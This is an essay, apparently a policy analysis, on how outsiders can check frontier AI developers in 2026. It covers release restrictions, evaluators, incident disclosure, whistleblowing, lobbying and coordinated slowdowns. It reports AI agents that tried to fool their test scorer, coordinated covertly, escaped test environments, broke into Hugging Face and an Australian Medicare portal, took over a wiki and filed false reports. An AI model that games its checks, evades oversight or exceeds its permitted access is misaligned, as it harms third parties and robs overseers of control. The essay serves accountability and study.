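In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers did. In June the company offered a version more broadly, with cybersecurity tasks blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

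That version was Fable 5. On some topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. It wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

Withholding Mythos Preview, its best model, from most customers for two months probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, and it is good evidence that the managers took the danger seriously. But they decided when the restriction began, who was exempt and when it ended. No American law would have stopped them from releasing the model to everyone in April. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. That was also the company's own decision, and no American law required it.

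A self-imposed limit can become a constraint if the company gives someone else the power to lift it. Suppose Anthropic had promised in April to keep Mythos Preview restricted until the UK institute agreed to a wider release. The institute, rather than Anthropic, would then have decided in June whether to release the same model to the same customers.

### What an evaluator's report can set in motion

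Embedded evaluators can't delay or stop a model. The METR team at Anthropic has no such power, and neither did the outsiders who spent three weeks at OpenAI. But their findings can reach people who have some power to do so. A director might refuse to approve a launch after reading a finding. The European Commission could use a published finding to justify demanding documents, and California's attorney general could compare it with what the company had told the public.

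On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

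The order of events doesn't show whether METR's report prompted the disclosure or Anthropic's lawyers wanted it in the filing anyway.

Anthropic did not announce a pause. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. In February it had dropped its commitment to pause, so this was consistent with its policy. The policy now mostly requires the company to explain itself, and nobody outside the company had to agree that training could continue.

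Anthropic deserves some credit for applying the threshold to what it expected, since a company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold met could have argued about forecasts for months. But meeting the threshold now serves only as a warning and doesn't automatically trigger any protective measures. Investors probably had the clearest legal claim of any outsiders, because they can sue over a misleading share filing. But they would be suing for money, and some may have bought the shares because of the acceleration.

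### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November, two weeks after that filing, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

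OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

The report relies largely on what employees believe, and neither company has published the tests. But the option the staff were debating shows the main gap in almost every power described so far, which is that blocking a model's release doesn't stop the company from using it internally. Suppose Northlake finishes a model in January, and a regulator blocks its release until July. Northlake's 400 engineers spend those six months using the model to write code and run experiments, and by July they have a successor. The regulator has protected the public from misuse of the January model and cost Northlake half a year of sales. But it may not have slowed the research at all, and it hasn't reduced the risk that the model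 does something harmful on Northlake's own computers.

That risk is real, since several of the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 began in test environments, with no customer involved. A strict release rule could even make things worse if it leads a company to keep its strongest models for internal use, because outsiders would then see less of those models while the company continued to benefit from them.

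Anthropic's answer to Axios therefore describes the problem better, but it still leaves the decision with Anthropic. OpenAI's answer was about releases, the only decision that one of its committees already has explicit power to refuse.

Few outsiders could delay or stop a company's internal use of a model. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use but can't forbid it. The European Commission would first have to establish that the AI Act applies to models that a company never sells. The August framework might limit employees' access during a review, but only to a model that the developer has chosen to submit. The remaining check is the company's own board, but no signer of the accord has said that its new committee will have to approve internal deployments as well as releases.

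The simplest way to close part of the gap would be to require outside approval earlier. A developer could agree that outsiders must sign off before more than a few dozen employees use a new model, or before it runs unattended on the company's network. This would be harder to enforce than a release rule because internal use isn't public. Embedded evaluators could help, since they already work inside the company.

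### The case against an outside veto

The Fable 5 order gives opponents of outside vetoes most of the material they need.

Officials can be wrong about the danger. If Anthropic's account is accurate, they shut down a model over minor flaws that rival products could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the evidence, but the government never published its own description, so the public has only Anthropic's.

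Delay can also do harm. The order switched off Mythos 5 as well, so organisations using it to defend important systems lost it for more than two weeks, while attackers using other models faced no such interruption.

A government could also restrict a model for political reasons. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic still didn't know the reason for them when they ended. This sequence doesn't prove a motive. But a secret order against one company, from a government already in dispute with it, is what an abuse of power would look like from the outside, and other developers have probably noticed that.

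Supporters of a veto can accept all of this and still want one, because managers also make mistakes, which can be harder to reverse than a reviewer's. Suppose a month's delay would cost Northlake and its customers $50 million, and the incident a reviewer fears would cost $10 billion. If the delay would prevent the incident, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of the incident is above 0.5%. Critics worry about such a low threshold because a cautious reviewer can nearly always imagine a 0.5% chance of something terrible, and would then block nearly everything.

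Much therefore depends on procedure. Rules could have required the government to state its reasons in writing, apply the same standard to every developer with a similar model, and defend the order before a judge within days. The block could have lapsed unless officials renewed it. Such protections would reduce all three dangers but not remove them. They would also make a veto easier for developers to accept, so a developer that still rejected one couldn't blame its refusal on what happened in June.

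The White House had refused to create a formal veto over new models and kept its review voluntary. The government still stopped Anthropic's Fable 5, using a power designed for trade, which has fewer safeguards than a law written for this purpose probably would.

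## What comes out when something goes wrong

Outsiders learn little about a company's candour from a good test result. Northlake will publish the news that its evaluators found nothing wrong with a new model whether it is open or secretive. But if one of its agents breaks into a hospital's computers and nobody outside has noticed, a secretive company would say as little as it could, so how Northlake acts in the following weeks is better evidence of its candour than years of good news.

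Four questions help to judge a company's response, in this order:

1. Who discovered the event? A company earns little credit for admitting what a victim or a journalist has already found.
2. How long did the company take to tell the people affected and the authorities? Part of any delay is the time it took to notice, which depends on its monitoring. The rest is the time it took to speak, which is mostly a choice.
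3. Did outsiders see the raw records, or only the company's summary of them?
4. Did anything change afterwards, and did the change cost the company anything?

The law mostly affects how soon a company reports an incident. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts on the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that discovers it late because it monitors its models badly can also report it later.

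### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The models ran as agents in closed test environments with some of their usual safeguards off. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and copied private code.

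OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. Its chronology shows that staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
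- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff found the connection to the break-in. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

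So OpenAI took a long time to notice the incident but disclosed it quickly once it had. That speed is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably soon have identified OpenAI as responsible anyway.

The report itself is better evidence. Platformer pointed out that no American law required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and the report includes the embarrassing decision of 27 June. But Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own account, published four weeks earlier, contained more technical evidence.

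OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the alerts in June and July also worked, and the people who responded to them misjudged what they had found. OpenAI's new procedure deals with this problem more directly. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

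On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. This was a real sacrifice because a lot of work had already gone into the model, though the company chose to stop and can decide when to resume.

### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to examine how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the data.

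On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a partly overlapping set of 1,196, covering agents that had used the main message board. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so they no longer had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the set was nearly complete.

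About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found from the records that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said that the agents broke in to steal answers to the test, but the agents already knew how to produce those answers. Wanting to fool the scorer is a more worrying motive than theft, because models that try to deceive a scorer might also try to deceive the people who check them.

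OpenAI set the scope, however, and it left out most of the questions about OpenAI itself. The investigators could not assess:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good

The investigation covered the period from 26 June, a month after the first missed warning. The investigators couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to go through the transcripts, and wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, considered the investigation's limits more frightening than its findings. The later three-week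 exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring partly filled one of these gaps.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. But the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except what they marked in the text. That is a much better result than METR got from Anthropic in November.

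They admit in a footnote that they knew while editing that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future accidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates airliner crashes in the United States whether or not the airline agrees.

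### The emails that neither report covered

The investigation's dates and scope would have excluded anything employees had told executives in the spring. That information came out through the press. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story of 29 September, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

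The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed, according to the story excerpt in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The Times saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning, but the only evidence that nothing changed is their word. Hindsight also makes such emails look more decisive than they were, because employees of a large company raise many concerns and reporters look for the ones that came true. But the executives' reported answer is damaging whatever happened later, because they gave the release schedule as the reason to carry on and didn't say that the monitoring was adequate. Nobody outside the company could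 overrule them.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Its task was to research medical spending. When it couldn't get the data it was looking for from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

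Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays using almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 to report it, a total delay of 83 days. It may have needed some of those 29 days to work out what the agent had done, but it could have warned the government about the flaw in its server while it investigated.

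OpenAI sent the warning to an address for security tips from the public, where officials saw it almost 36 hours later. The Australian government was responsible for some of the remaining delay, since the prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. He also dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents.

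OpenAI had offered supporting evidence in its email, but officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI began publishing such cases systematically only after outsiders exposed one it had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki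 incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

The framework was released on 16 September with six reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, including during development. It is therefore broader in one respect than a rule about harm, because a wiki full of agents' messages might hurt nobody and still be an important warning.

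By 16 October the total was 19. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one of the newest, which OpenAI marked as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI's report didn't name the website, perhaps for a good security reason, so a journalist can't ask the owner when OpenAI got in touch.

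OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

The dates allow a rough comparison of four OpenAI incidents. The figures are days from the start of each event.

| Incident | OpenAI noticed its agents' role | OpenAI told those affected | The public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 | 9 | 5, from Hugging Face; 10, from OpenAI |
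| Medicare portal, 19 June | 54 at most | 83 | 97 |
| Unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | 67 to 96 | Unclear | About 110 |
| Attempt by an AI grader to file false reports, 6 October | 10 at most | Unclear | 10 at most |

OpenAI has probably become much faster at finding incidents, but the last row of the table exaggerates the improvement. In mid-October, an incident from 6 October could appear only if OpenAI had found it within ten days. One that takes three months to find will not appear until January.

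Less is public about Anthropic's incidents. The company reported four break-ins by Claude models, which is bad news of the same kind, and has agreed to let METR investigate. The terms of that investigation can be compared with OpenAI's: who picks the transcripts, which dates are covered, and whether METR may examine Anthropic's monitoring and response as well as its models' behaviour. If METR may examine the response, Anthropic will have accepted more than OpenAI did in August.

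### What employees can say

Records show what agents did, but employees are often the only source for what managers knew, so it matters what happens to employees who talk.

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. A few weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

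In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed a request that AI companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half of the signers were anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later asked Altman how OpenAI protected whistleblowers.

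The law has since improved. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a danger or a breach, and it stops frontier developers from using a contract to silence them. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and brief directors every quarter. In Europe, the AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

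The case of the two OpenAI employees shows how much California's law leaves out. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. An employee who thinks that monitoring is poor may also struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough to count as catastrophic under the law.

In September, OpenAI announced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). But the two employees had already reached top executives. Another channel would have helped them only if it led to people who could overrule those executives, such as the company's safety and security committee.

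Several people have said that AI companies pushed them out for raising concerns:

- Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said that the company fired her in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that she had resigned.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in 2024. He said that a memo to the board about weak security was part of the reason, while OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure.
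- In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

None of these disputes is known to have ended in a public ruling, so they don't establish that a company retaliated. They may still discourage other employees, who can see that the person left and that no court decided who was right.

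### Why a longer list may be a better sign

Nearly everything in this comparison of delays counts against OpenAI, partly because OpenAI published the dates. A company that disclosed nothing would not appear in the table.

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on three things:

published = incidents × share the company detects × share it discloses

Suppose Northlake has 30 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and publishes all 24 that it detects. Its rival Eastmoor has 100, detects 20% and publishes a quarter of those, which is five. Anyone who ranks the two companies by their published lists will prefer Eastmoor, even though it had more than three times as many incidents. Northlake's managers will notice this and may look less hard for incidents the next year.

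A long list doesn't prove honesty either, since the company's models may just misbehave a lot. One way to separate the two explanations is to take the incidents that outsiders found independently and count how many the company had already disclosed. If researchers find ten of Northlake's incidents and eight are already on its website, Northlake is probably disclosing most of what outsiders could find. OpenAI did poorly on this test at first, because outsiders revealed both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki episode before it did. It later found the Medicare breach itself and reported it, though slowly.

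This method misses incidents that never leave a company's network. The Decoder noted that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its spring pilot, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. An evaluator with access to internal logs could report what share of the incidents it finds there each company has published, even if it had to keep the details secret.

Regulators can also encourage disclosure by reducing the penalties for those who report their own violations. American aviation authorities generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so a similar rule for AI developers would have to specify whether an agent's break-in at another company counts as an accident, a crime or neither.

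## What companies ask of lawmakers and of one another

A legislature or regulator would have to write any waiver for developers that report their own agents' break-ins, and AI companies would lobby over its terms. That lobbying is useful evidence of whether they accept limits on their development. Nearly every frontier developer says it favours some regulation, but a company can say this without committing itself to any particular rule. A company that doesn't want to be limited has a reason to fight a specific bill, because the bill might pass.

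Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony did not predict how OpenAI would respond to an actual bill. In May of that year he told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties before training, and argued that such rules should come from Congress. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may sincerely have changed his mind.

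### Where the companies stood on each bill

The table covers the state bills and federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A dash means the company has no well-documented position on that bill.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Federal pre-emption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Says it helped to pass it | Opposed a 2025 attempt; wants federal law to be a minimum |
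| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for another way to comply | Welcomed the final version | Calls it a model for Congress | Wants it |
| Google | Objected | – | – | – | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Objected | Called it a positive step after the governor signed | – | – | Lobbied for it in 2025, according to the Financial Times |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic looks the most willing of the companies in the table, but in July 2024 it told SB 1047's sponsor that it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to let the state sue over actual harm or an imminent threat, but not over poor precautions alone. Legislators made many of these changes, which removed much of what would have let an outsider act before an accident. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its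 costs", though he wasn't certain.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that caution by arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That was a respectable argument at the time, but a company unwilling to accept rules would have made it too.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days after legislators removed its requirement for outside audits and three weeks before the governor signed it. In August, OpenAI had written to the governor asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Since the federal agreements were voluntary, a company could have replaced a duty that the attorney general enforces with one that nobody enforces. The enacted law's provision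 on federal standards is much narrower.

In New York, both companies welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the governor had settled on a weaker version that dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Six months earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt small companies. Because the companies' support came so late, it is weak evidence of what either would have accepted.

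SB 315 is better evidence because it requires annual outside audits. The evidence for Anthropic's support is mainly Amodei's statement in the June essay. OpenAI's support is conditional, since the company wants Congress to copy the state laws and then override them.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more clearly over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that an OpenAI representative had testified for the bill. Anthropic opposed it. By June, OpenAI was proposing a federal framework without such blanket protection, so it had either changed its position or wanted different things from different legislatures.

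Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to interpret because xAI was a young company then, and the bill would have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers, including xAI, to describe their training data, though that law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Following the money

Federal filings show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals reveal almost nothing about the companies' positions, because the filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Meta's total also covers many issues besides AI.

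It is easier to tell which side election spending supports. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and put about $65 million into them, according to the New York Times.

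Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI says it doesn't fund such committees, so his donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's and Meta's donations are about those companies. But he is OpenAI's president, and he was paying to defeat the legislator who wrote a safety law that OpenAI later welcomed. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor another safety law would probably notice his donations more than OpenAI's later approval.

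### What the 2026 proposals would let an outsider do

During 2026 the companies began to publish proposals of their own, and these differ most on whether an outsider could stop anything.

OpenAI published its federal blueprint on 2 June. Khan (2026) reviewed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release and large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If CAISI were understaffed, the companies would therefore be almost as free as they are now.

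Khan's other main worry is that Congress could cancel the state laws on the day it passed the bill, before methods exist for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself. Developers might then spend years under neither the state laws nor a federal replacement. She also notes that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and that a developer could still decide for itself what to redact.

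Eight days later, Amodei took a different position in his essay. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by a government agency or government-licensed private testers. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release, but the June proposal did not cover training or internal deployment.

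In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is funded by them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, a federal agency supervises it, and the law makes most firms that deal with the public join. A body that AI companies were free to leave would lack the more important parts of that model.

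Rubio-Licht also describes two proposals from September. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. Musk suggested that the large American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and the motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. They would also learn a lot about one another's products.

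Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under the plan, as summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), testers' findings could lead to a block on internal training as well as on releases. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

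| Proposal | What outsiders could do | Could anyone stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI tests before release; auditors check compliance every year | No |
| Amodei, June | An agency or licensed testers assess four risks | Yes, its release |
| Hassabis, July | An industry body tests before release | Depends on whether the law backs it |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluators work inside developers | No such power reported |
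| Amodei, November | Testing as in June, plus embedded evaluators | Yes, its release and internal training |

The November plan covers what a company does before its product goes on sale, which most existing rules don't. It is also the furthest from becoming law. Amodei called it an early outline, and a company risks less by backing an outline than by backing a bill with support in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, is weaker than the November plan, but Congress could pass it.

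### The call to slow down together

Employees used the phrase "pacing the frontier" before a chief executive did. Pielemeier (2026) reports in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* that 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement by that name in July, asking the US government to help gain time for safety work.

Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, and said he did not mean halting training. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might attempt. Within 6 to 12 months, he worried, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have helped little because the models were too weak to teach researchers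 much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies host embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. The second requires cooperation from rivals and, for some kinds of agreement, help from the government.

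Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the idea within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him telling companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also rejected an approval process that would override product liability, the law under which people sue over harmful products.

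### Why a company might wait for its rivals

Sacks's reply is strongest if slowing down alone achieves something. A small example shows when it doesn't.

Northlake and its rival Eastmoor each decide whether to slow down or race. If they choose the same pace, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Both also bear the expected cost of an accident, whoever causes it: 1 each if both slow down, 4 each if one races, and 7 each if both race. After subtracting that cost, each company is left with 9 if both slow down and 3 if both race. If only one races, it is left with 10 and the other with 0.

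| | Eastmoor slows | Eastmoor races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Northlake slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **Northlake races** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Northlake does better by racing, whether Eastmoor limits itself (10 rather than 9) or races (3 rather than 0). Eastmoor is in the same position, so both race and get 3, although each would get 9 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Northlake can honestly want a limit on both companies while refusing to adopt one alone.

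An agreement without a penalty wouldn't last, because each company would gain 1 by cheating. If the penalty were more than 1, each company would do better to keep the agreement as long as the other did. If it were more than 3, Northlake would do better to slow down even if it expected Eastmoor to cheat. So a company in this position should want a large penalty, enforced against itself as well.

Now suppose Northlake's managers think accidents are nearly impossible. They expect to earn about 10 whether both companies race or both slow down, so a shared limit gains them nothing, and any paperwork makes it a loss. They would therefore oppose the rule. But both they and the worried managers in the first version would race until the rule took effect, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by how fast the company builds.

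The numbers are invented, and the real choice isn't all or nothing. A leading company can often slow down a little without losing its lead, and its caution might persuade others to follow, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". If real payoffs are closer to this, companies have less excuse for waiting.

### What antitrust law forbids

Sacks conflated two ways of slowing down. Any company may slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to do so is riskier, because agreements between rivals to produce less can violate antitrust law. If two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread goes up, and their reasons for agreeing will matter little to a judge. A joint pause in training could look similar. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent one, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, lists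 restricting output among the main harms to look for when competitors work together.

The antitrust risk depends on how a court would treat the agreement. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason. A proposal in Lawfare would have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help with shared tests, but a joint limit on how fast companies improve their products would still be much harder to defend.

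The antitrust concern is real, but it excuses less than companies sometimes imply. Competitors can generally lobby together for a law, even one that would limit them all, without breaking antitrust rules. They can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, using a decades-old procedure. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A company that wanted to prove them wrong could submit a narrow agreement for review and publish the department's answer.

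### What China changes

A deal among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose the lead is eight months, and American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The American companies would make six months of progress while the Chinese developers made twelve, and the lead would shrink to two months. It would probably shrink less than that, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from. But a longer slowdown could erase the lead.

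Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means, mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. He also wrote that the three steps needn't happen strictly in order, so American companies could reach an agreement among themselves without waiting for Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that Amodei never shows how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance. If a lead of a few months matters less than Amodei thinks, companies have more room to slow down than they admit. Anyone who cites China as the reason not to slow down at all should say how large a lead would be enough.

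### Telling a sincere condition from an excuse

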